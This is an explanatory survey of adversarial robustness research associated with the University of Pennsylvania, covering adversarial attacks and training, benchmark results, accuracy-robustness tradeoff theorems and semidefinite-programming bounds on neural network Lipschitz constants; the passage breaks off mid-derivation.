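# Robustness theory at the University of Pennsylvania: Lipschitz bounds, constrained learning and probabilistic robustness

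## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the researchers at Penn

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the right output when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Neural networks that classify images lack it unless trained for it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small for a person to notice could arbitrarily change a deep network's prediction, and called such altered inputs "adversarial examples". The same altered images often fooled a second network with different layers or different training data, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained model.

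From 2019 on, Hamed Hassani, George Pappas and their students and co-authors at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) studied the mathematics of this failure and training methods that prevent it. Their papers build on a few definitions and tools, most of them developed elsewhere.

### Standard risk and adversarial risk

A classifier is a function f_θ that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns K probabilities, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest probability. Here θ stands for the network's weights. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, for its experiments. In CIFAR-10, x holds the red, green and blue values of a 32-by-32-pixel photograph, so d = 3,072, and the K = 10 classes include airplane, cat, horse and truck.

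A loss ℓ(f_θ(x), y) measures how poorly the output matches the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. It equals 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when the probability is 0.1.

The perturbation set Δ contains every change δ that an attacker may add to x. It is usually a ball, Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}, whose shape depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The most common test on CIFAR-10 uses the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ in Δ, that the classifier gets wrong although it gets x right.

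Ordinary training looks for weights that minimize the standard risk, the average loss over the data distribution:

min_θ E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

Robust training minimizes the adversarial risk:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The maximum is inside the average because the attacker sees each input and picks a separate δ for it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max problem central to the field. The problem is appealing because a very small adversarial risk rules out every attack within Δ, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the inner maximum is hard to compute, because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of δ and no practical method is sure to find the highest one.

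### Attacks, and training against them

Small changes do so much damage partly because there are so many of them. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each input by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to work on them too. It introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that moves every input once, by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. One network of the time misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

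Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single jump with several smaller steps. The name comes from descent on the negative loss; the attack climbs the loss itself. One step reads:

δ ← Π_Δ[ δ + η · sign(∇_δ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)) ]

The gradient ∇_δ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each coordinate increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the step size η. The projection Π_Δ then moves the result to the nearest point of Δ, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. If ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, a coordinate at 7/255 with a positive gradient moves to 9/255, and the projection clips it to 8/255. A coordinate at −3/255 with a negative gradient moves to −5/255, which is within the range, so it stays there.

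Adversarial training runs this loop on each batch of training images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images instead of the originals. Ten steps per batch is common on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a training iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

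Mądry and colleagues found good evidence, though not a proof, that PGD comes close to the true maximum. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Because PGD returns some member of Δ, the loss it reaches is at most the worst-case loss, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

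Two variants of the training loss recur in later comparisons. TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, adds to the loss on the clean image a weighted penalty on the gap between the prediction there and the prediction at the worst nearby point:

ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + β · max_{δ∈Δ} D(f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ))

Here D measures how far apart two predictions are, and β sets the weight. The design follows from the identity that robust error equals natural error plus boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

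MART, introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* by Zou, Wang and colleagues, applies a similar penalty most heavily to images that the model classifies poorly. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the weight on the penalty as 6 × (1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the true class of the clean image. An image with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.6, and an image with p = 0.2 gets 4.8. Both methods train on smooth stand-ins for the classification error, a substitution that members of the Penn group later criticized.

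### Robustness measured by attack

A weak attack can make a defense look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to standard PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. A defense can easily exploit the use of cross-entropy, even by accident. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, but the probability of the top class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0, so PGD has no direction to follow.

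Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified image, the basic form of that loss is the negative of the true class's lead over the runner-up, divided by the gap between the first and third scores. Scores of 10, 6 and 2 give −0.5, and so do scores of 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

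RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to defended models and lists a lower figure where some other attack has achieved one. These are some of its entries for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defense | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues, TRADES (ε = 0.031) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
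| Zou and colleagues, MART | 87.50% | 56.29% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The network from Bartoldson and colleagues holds first place, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. A month later, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) gave first place to MeanSparse, a modified version of that network that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. But an attack adapted to the modification lowers MeanSparse's score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%, so 73.71% is the better figure for the state of the art.

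The leading entry owes its position mostly to scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images with ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss, both already years old. Under Zhang and colleagues' decomposition, its robust error of 26.29% consists of 6.32% natural error and 19.97% boundary error, so most of its failures are images it classifies correctly until someone attacks them. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original label to people, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target.

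The Penn group's CIFAR-10 experiments mostly used much smaller networks, with 18 layers. A fairer comparison for the group's tables from 2021 to 2023 is therefore the best 18-layer entry on RobustBench, which reaches 58.50% using 100 million synthetic images.

### Robustness with a certificate

A failed attack does not prove that every other attack would fail. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) distinguished empirical defenses, which hold up against known attacks, from certified defenses, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction. Exact methods determine whether such a perturbation exists for each input, but in 2019 they did not scale past networks with about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods either prove that an input is safe or reach no conclusion, which can happen even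 when the input is safe. Some of them bound the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Cohen and colleagues judged those bounds very loose on expressive networks, and tightening them was the first problem the Penn group took up.

Making a network provably robust can lower its accuracy on clean images. RobustBench includes one small five-layer network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, close to its 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

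Randomized smoothing is the best-known certificate that holds with a stated probability. It turns any classifier f into a new one, g, which returns the class that f most often chooses when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x. If f picks the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g's prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64; raising p_A to 0.99 and lowering p_B to 0.01 increases it to 1.16. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. This chance of error comes only from the sampling, and a correct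 certificate covers every perturbation within the radius. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%, and each certificate took 110 seconds. The radius is also modest, since the usual ℓ∞ ball on the far smaller CIFAR-10 images includes points at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from its centre.

### The researchers and their problems

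Hassani and Pappas, both professors of electrical and systems engineering at Penn, supervised Alexander Robey. His doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), collects much of the later work. Alejandro Ribeiro, Manfred Morari and the statistician Edgar Dobriban were also on Penn's faculty. Mahyar Fazlyab earned his doctorate at Penn and stayed as a postdoctoral researcher. Luiz Chamon wrote his thesis there under Ribeiro and had moved to the University of California, Berkeley, by 2021. Adel Javanmard at the University of Southern California and Volkan Cevher at EPFL in Lausanne were regular collaborators.

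In papers with Javanmard and with Dobriban, Hassani studied how much clean accuracy a model must lose to become robust, using models simple enough to solve exactly. Fazlyab, Robey, Hassani, Morari and Pappas worked on tightening the loose Lipschitz bounds. Chamon and Ribeiro developed a theory of learning under constraints, which offered an alternative to penalties such as the one in TRADES. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) explained that someone has to tune the penalty's weight for each task, and that classical learning theory gives guarantees on new data for the weighted sum but not for its separate parts. They proposed minimizing adversarial risk subject to a ceiling on the average clean loss. They also criticized adversarial training because PGD is not guaranteed to find a perturbation close to the worst one.

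In the next two projects, Robey, Pappas and Hassani questioned the objective itself. With Chamon, they argued that guarding against the worst perturbation is often too strict, and studied classifiers that may fail on a small share of perturbations. With Cevher and his student Fabian Latorre, they then examined the mismatch between the loss that adversarial training uses and the errors it should prevent.

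FGSM appeared in 2014, a year after adversarial examples got their name, and PGD training followed in 2017. TRADES and randomized smoothing came out in early 2019, a few months before Penn's first Lipschitz paper. AutoAttack, MART and the results on the drawbacks of robustness date from 2020. The constrained formulation followed in 2021, probabilistic robustness in 2022 and the critique of the training loss in 2023. By the end of 2023 the group had also begun studying jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a language model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. The last three chapters of Robey's thesis are about jailbreaks.

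## How much accuracy robustness costs in models that can be solved exactly

Robust image classifiers usually make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel matched 96 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Under the ℓ∞ norm at ε = 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average. The average gap was 3.50 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm at ε = 0.5, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

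These averages don't show whether the loss is unavoidable or comes from current training methods. For some simple kinds of data, mathematicians can calculate the most accurate predictor and the most robust one, and check whether they are the same. Hassani and his co-authors did this for two Gaussian classes, linear regression and a simple neural network.

### Two Gaussian classes

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) studies data with two labels, where y is +1 with probability π and −1 otherwise. The input x is Gaussian with mean μ when y is +1 and −μ when y is −1, and has variance 1 in every direction.

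The Bayes classifier is the one with the lowest clean error that any classifier can reach. For each x, it chooses the class with the larger product of class share and probability density. The logarithm of the ratio of these products is

ln[ π p(x | +1) / ((1 − π) p(x | −1)) ] = 2 x·μ − q, where q = ln((1 − π)/π)

The Bayes classifier therefore predicts +1 when x·μ > q/2. Its prediction depends only on t = x·μ/‖μ‖, the position of x along the line through the two means, and the threshold is at t = q/(2‖μ‖). When the classes are equally common, q = 0 and the threshold is halfway between the means. If class +1 is more common, q is negative and the threshold moves towards the mean of the rarer class.

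The optimal robust classifier is harder to find, because the prediction at one point affects the robust error at every point within ε of it. Dobriban and colleagues first proved that a single threshold on t is optimal under ℓ2 perturbations. An attacker can push any input within ε of an error region into it, which amounts to growing the region by ε in every direction. Among all regions with the same Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when they grow this way. Replacing each error region with a half-space of equal probability therefore cannot raise the clean or the robust error. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, then implies that a single threshold can achieve errors no larger than those given by the two half-spaces.

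The second step is to choose the threshold c. The attacker moves inputs from class +1 down by ε and inputs from class −1 up by ε. The robust error is then

π · P(t ≤ c + ε | +1) + (1 − π) · P(t ≥ c − ε | −1)

This is the clean error for two classes whose means are at distance ‖μ‖ − ε from the origin instead of ‖μ‖. If ε < ‖μ‖, the best threshold is therefore q/(2(‖μ‖ − ε)). If ε is larger, the attacker can make the classes indistinguishable, and no classifier does better than always guessing the more common class.

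With balanced classes, q = 0 and both thresholds are zero, so the same classifier minimizes both clean and robust error. If ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 0.5, attacks raise its error from 2.3% to 6.7%, but giving up clean accuracy would not reduce the robust error.

Now suppose that class +1 makes up 90% of the data. Then q = ln(1/9) = −2.197, and the thresholds are −2.197/4 and −2.197/3.

| Classifier | Threshold on t | Clean error | Robust error |
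|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | −0.549 | 1.22% | 3.53% |
| Optimal robust | −0.732 | 1.31% | 3.37% |

Any threshold between these two is a compromise, and any threshold outside this range is worse on both measures than one of the two. Robustness raises the overall clean error only slightly, but the increase comes entirely from the rare class, whose clean error rises from 7.3% to 10.2%, while that of the common class falls from 0.5% to 0.3%.

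Robustness lowers accuracy more when the classes overlap more. Dobriban and colleagues illustrated their theorem with ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a 20/80 class split. Their formulas give the Bayes classifier a clean error of 11.2% and a robust error of 20.8%, and the optimal robust classifier 13.7% and 18.6%. Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than always guessing the larger class, which gives an error of 20%.

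These limits hold for every classifier, including deep networks with unlimited training data. A third class can sharpen the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Dobriban and colleagues gave an example with class means at −μ, 0 and μ and class shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, in which a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, robustness can reduce accuracy even when the classes are balanced. An attacker can lower the score of a linear classifier with weights w by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights of the most robust linear classifier are found by moving each coordinate of μ towards zero by ε and setting coordinates smaller than ε in absolute value to zero. Take μ = (2, 0.4) and ε = 0.5. The Bayes classifier uses both coordinates and has a clean error of 2.1% and a robust error of 7.3%. The robust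 classifier uses only the first coordinate, which raises the clean error to 2.3% and lowers the robust error to 6.7%.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside one special case, a linear transformer trained adversarially loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) showed that the loss of clean accuracy vanishes in high dimensions if the classifier may fail on a small share of perturbations.

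### Linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, turned to predicting a number. The input x has p independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the output is y = x·θ₀ + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The learner predicts x·θ, and the loss is the squared error. Apart from a scale factor, the standard risk is

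S(θ) = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε does the most damage by moving x along θ, which shifts the prediction by ε‖θ‖. If the clean error was r, the squared error becomes (|r| + ε‖θ‖)². Since r is Gaussian with variance S, the average of |r| is √(2S/π), and the adversarial risk is

A(θ) = S(θ) + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖ · √S(θ) + ε²‖θ‖²

The standard risk is lowest at θ = θ₀. The adversarial risk also depends on the length of θ, because larger coefficients make the prediction more sensitive to the input. Javanmard and colleagues proved that the best compromises are all shrunken copies of θ₀. For σ = 1, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the two formulas give:

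| Coefficients | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 θ₀ | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 θ₀ | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first three rows lie on the Pareto curve, the set of pairs for which neither risk can fall without the other rising. The first steps along the curve add little standard risk. Shrinking the coefficients by a fifth raises it by 4% and lowers the adversarial risk by about 10%. Shrinking below roughly 0.52 raises both risks.

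The Pareto curve assumes that the learner knows θ₀. In practice the learner has only n samples, so Javanmard and colleagues calculated what adversarial training achieves when n and p are both large and their ratio is fixed. Their proof reduces the high-dimensional training problem to an optimization over five numbers, and simulations with p = 1,000 closely matched the predictions. As n/p grows, adversarial training approaches the Pareto curve, so more data can remove the losses due to limited samples but not the tradeoff between the two risks.

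With fewer samples than dimensions, training against small or moderate perturbations can lower the standard risk as well as the robust risk, probably because the term ε‖θ‖ penalizes large coefficients and so keeps the model from fitting noise. This benefit fades as the number of samples grows. At n/p = 10, the standard risk is nearly flat for very small ε and then rises quickly.

### When more parameters hurt

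In linear regression the number of parameters equals the input dimension, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separated them with a random features model, a network with one hidden layer of N units:

f(x) = θ₁ s(w₁·x) + … + θ_N s(w_N·x)

The hidden weights w are random and fixed, so training changes only θ. The function s applies the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then subtracts a constant. The data again follow a linear rule with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions. Hassani and Javanmard derived an exact formula for the adversarial risk after adversarial training, in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion.

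Without an attacker, the model shows "double descent". As units are added, its test error falls, rises to a peak when N is about equal to n, then falls again, and it is lowest for an infinitely wide network. But with three samples per dimension, no noise and ε up to 0.5, the adversarial risk is lowest at a finite width and rises beyond it. In one setting with ε = 0.1 and at least 100 samples per dimension, adding units increases the adversarial risk over the whole range of widths.

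With three samples per dimension and ε ≥ 1, the adversarially trained model has a higher adversarial risk at every width than a model that always predicts zero. But attacks of this size are very strong. The true coefficients have length 1, so an attack would shift the predictions of a model that used them by at least 1, which is the standard deviation of the signal.

Other theoretical work suggested that larger models help. For certain data distributions, a model that fits all its training data needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/N), so fitting the data smoothly takes many parameters. Hassani and Javanmard replied that a robust model may not need to fit every training point. Large networks have also done better in practice on images. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with both network size and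 dataset size. The random features model probably understates the value of width, since its hidden units cannot adapt to the data and the rule it has to learn is linear. It still shows that width can be harmful, and that the benefits of overparametrization on clean data do not necessarily carry over to attacked data.

### The case that images are different

Gaussian classes overlap, so even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes near the boundary. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that image classes do not overlap, and that robustness need not cost any accuracy for them. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For every training image in four datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label, and then did the same for the test images:

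| Dataset | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy examples in the last two datasets, such as three of SVHN's 73,257 training images.

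For r-separated data, the classifier that predicts the class nearest to the input x makes no errors, clean or robust, for any attack up to size r. If an attacker changes a CIFAR-10 training image of a truck by 0.031, the result is still within 0.031 of a truck and, by the triangle inequality, at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every training image of another class.

But this classifier needs the distance to everything that belongs to a class, including images nobody has collected. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image in separated data can be closer to an image of another class than to any image of its own. A new image of a truck might be 0.3 from the nearest training image of a cat and 0.4 from the nearest training image of a truck. A nearest-neighbour classifier would get the truck wrong even though the classes were well separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledged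 that separation in finite datasets does not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods and poor generalization, and is not inherent in the images.

The paper's experiments support the claim about generalization. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, its accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced the corresponding gap for a TRADES network from 42.65 to 26.49 points and raised its robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. But that network's clean test accuracy was only 84.69%, compared with 93.87% for an ordinary network with dropout. The paper therefore offers an existence proof but no training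 method that closed the gap on CIFAR-10.

Robustness can also be hard to learn when the data is separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers data that a linear classifier can separate with a margin. The lower bound on the number of samples needed for robust learning depends on the dimension d, while the number needed for clean accuracy does not. Other kinds of data are also less cleanly separated than photographs. Five of the 13 non-image datasets in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) contain examples with nearly identical features but different labels.

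If the problem is generalization, more data should help. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even for simple distributions. It also describes robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training improves robustness on the training set but reduces it on the test set. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on synthetic images comes within 1.10 points of the undefended RobustBench network in clean accuracy, but the comparison favors the robust network, which had far more data and computation. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey reaches 99.50%, and the ten most robust models average 5.85 points lower.

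### Which premises fail for real data

The Gaussian theorem and the separation theorem do not contradict each other, because no distribution satisfies the premises of both. Dobriban and colleagues noted that a Gaussian mixture is not r-separated, and that separating it by cutting off the overlapping parts would cause a large test error. An earlier example by Tsipras and colleagues, often cited as evidence that the trade-off is inevitable, also uses overlapping Gaussians. Yang and colleagues pointed out that its proof requires the perturbation size ε to be at least as large as the distance between the class means, while the perturbations in usual attacks on images are much smaller than the distance between classes.

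The premise of class imbalance also fails on the standard benchmark, CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. The two-class theorem predicts no loss for balanced classes under the ℓ2 norm, but Bunzel found an average loss of 3.50 points there, so something other than imbalance must cause it. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) uses a Gaussian model to choose perturbation sizes for datasets in which a few classes dominate, where imbalance matters more. It cautions that only the direction of the relationship should carry over to real networks, not the exact formula.

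The exact models also assume data that varies equally in all directions, while images vary mainly along far fewer. *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2024) summarizes a result by Javanmard and Mehrabi for inputs that depend on a few hidden variables. If each hidden variable affects the input strongly enough, a small perturbation of the input barely changes what can be inferred about that variable. The Bayes classifier's robust error then approaches its clean error as the input dimension grows, and the trade-off disappears.

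Even with overlapping classes, the best robust classifier stays close to the Bayes classifier when ε is small. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that the distance between their decision boundaries is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. Consistent with this bound, halving ε from 0.5 to 0.25 in the 90/10 example reduces the shift in the threshold from 0.183 to 0.078, and the extra clean error from 0.09 to 0.02 percentage points.

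These bounds apply to a learner that knows the data distribution and can choose any decision boundary. For finite data, the theorem by Morris and colleagues requires more than about ε^(−1.5d) samples, a number with over 6,000 digits when ε = 8/255 and d = 3,072. The theorem also assumes that both classes occur everywhere in the input space, which is the opposite of separation. It therefore gives little guidance about what a network can learn from 50,000 photographs.

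Bahmani warned against generalizing from models whose best predictors are linear or otherwise simple, and derived a bound that covers almost any data. For classification, the bound implies that a classifier's clean error and robust error add up to at least the share of inputs within ε of its decision boundary. In the 90/10 example, 3.2% of inputs are that close to the Bayes boundary, and the two errors add up to 4.75%. Robustness therefore lowers accuracy whenever every accurate classifier must have a boundary close to many inputs, as with overlapping Gaussians. Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that photographs can be classified accurately without such a boundary, so the loss on CIFAR-10 looks mostly like a failure of learning.

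Bahmani's bound for other losses depends on how much a predictor's output changes within distance ε of a typical input. Yang and colleagues estimated a similar quantity, a local Lipschitz constant averaged over the test images. On CIFAR-10 it was 426 for an ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 after TRADES with β = 6. These estimates come from a PGD-like search, so the true values may be higher. Smoother networks were generally more robust, although smoothing them further sometimes lowered their clean accuracy.

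## Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant by semidefinite programming

A certificate requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but a search like the one Yang and colleagues used can underestimate the constant.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y

Both norms here are ℓ2. For f(x) = 3x, L is 3. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, so its L is the steepest slope among these regions.

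### The radius that a Lipschitz constant certifies

Let f(x) be the network's K raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, and suppose that the top class leads the runner-up by a gap g. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close this gap. The smallest change in the output that does so lowers the top score by g/2 and raises the runner-up by g/2, and its length is g/√2. A perturbation δ moves the output by at most L‖δ‖, so the prediction cannot change as long as

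‖δ‖ < g / (√2 · L)

With scores of 6 and 2 and L = 10, the certified radius is 4/14.1, or 0.28. An upper bound on L can replace L in the formula, but a bound twice the true value halves the certified radius. A small L alone does not guarantee a large radius, because dividing all the scores by 1,000 divides both L and the gap between the scores by 1,000, which leaves the radius unchanged.

Unlike randomized smoothing, this certificate applies to the original network and has no chance of error from sampling. However, L is hard to compute. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) converts any instance of MAX-2SAT, the problem of finding the maximum number of conditions of the form "a or b" that can be true at once, into a ReLU network with a single input. The network's Lipschitz constant is that maximum times a known power of two, so an efficient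 algorithm for L would solve an NP-hard problem. Even approximating L to arbitrary accuracy is NP-hard, so practical methods compute upper bounds instead.

### Why the product of layer norms is too large

The simplest upper bound multiplies the layers' own Lipschitz constants. A weight matrix W stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, and a ReLU never moves its output further than its input moved. For a network with weight matrices W₀, …, W_ℓ, this gives

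L ≤ ‖W₀‖ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_ℓ‖

The bound is valid, but it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and it ignores almost everything about the activation function. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of the norms is 1,000,000, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0. The paper cites overestimates in the literature ranging from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

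A function with two hidden neurons is enough to show how a better method works:

f(x) = φ(x + b₁) − φ(x + b₂)

Here φ is the ReLU. The first weight matrix is the column (1, 1) and the second is the row (1, −1). Each has norm √2, so the product bound is 2. But with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = −1, f is 0 up to x = −1, rises with slope 1 until it reaches 2 at x = 1, and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A slope of 2 would require the second neuron's output to fall while the first neuron's output rises, and a ReLU's output never falls as its input increases.

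### One inequality for each neuron

Fazlyab, Robey, Hassani, Morari and Pappas used this property in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their method, LipSDP, describes each activation with a quadratic inequality, a technique control engineers use to prove that feedback systems are stable.

An activation function is slope-restricted if the slope between any two points on its graph lies between two constants α and β. For the ReLU and tanh, α = 0 and β = 1. Compare the network at two inputs that differ by δ. Let v be the resulting change in a neuron's input and w the change in its output. For α = 0 and β = 1, w lies between 0 and v, so w and v − w cannot have opposite signs:

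w(v − w) ≥ 0

For general α and β, the condition is (w − αv)(w − βv) ≤ 0. The rest of the derivation uses α = 0 and β = 1.

A network with one hidden layer has one such inequality per neuron. LipSDP multiplies the inequality for neuron i by a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and adds them all up. If T is the diagonal matrix of these weights, and v and w now stand for the lists of all neurons' changes, the sum is wᵀT(v − w) ≥ 0. The first layer gives v = W₀δ, and the output changes by W₁w. Now suppose that some L and T satisfy

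‖W₁w‖² − L²‖δ‖² + 2wᵀT(W₀δ − w) ≤ 0

for every δ and every w, including values of w that the network could never produce. For values that it can produce, the last term is at least zero, so the first two terms must add up to zero or less. That means ‖W₁w‖ ≤ L‖δ‖, and L is a valid Lipschitz bound.

The left side is a quadratic form in δ and w. Requiring that it never be positive is the same as requiring that its matrix be negative semidefinite, written ≼ 0. With a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, the condition is

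[ −L²I, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, W₁ᵀW₁ − 2T ] ≼ 0

This matrix is linear in the unknowns L² and T, so minimizing L² under the condition is a semidefinite program. Such programs are convex, and standard solvers find their global minimum in polynomial time.

In the two-neuron example, both neurons' inputs change by δ, and the condition becomes

(w₁ − w₂)² − L²δ² + 2λ₁w₁(δ − w₁) + 2λ₂w₂(δ − w₂) ≤ 0

With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and L = 1, the left side simplifies to −(δ − w₁ − w₂)², which is never positive, so LipSDP proves a bound of 1, half the product bound. No choice of λ₁ and λ₂ gives a smaller bound, because when w₁ = δ and w₂ = 0, the terms they multiply vanish and the condition reduces to L² ≥ 1.

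This calculation does not use the biases b₁ and b₂. If they are equal, f is zero everywhere, but LipSDP still gives 1 because its bound must hold for every choice of biases. Kuang and colleagues proved that this gap between the bound and the true constant can grow with width. They constructed networks with d hidden neurons whose true constant ranges from 0 to a multiple of d when only the biases change.

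### Deeper networks and the three variants

With several hidden layers, the output change of one layer, multiplied by the next weight matrix, is the input change of the next layer. Writing w₀ for δ and Tₖ for the part of T that belongs to hidden layer k, the condition for ℓ hidden layers is

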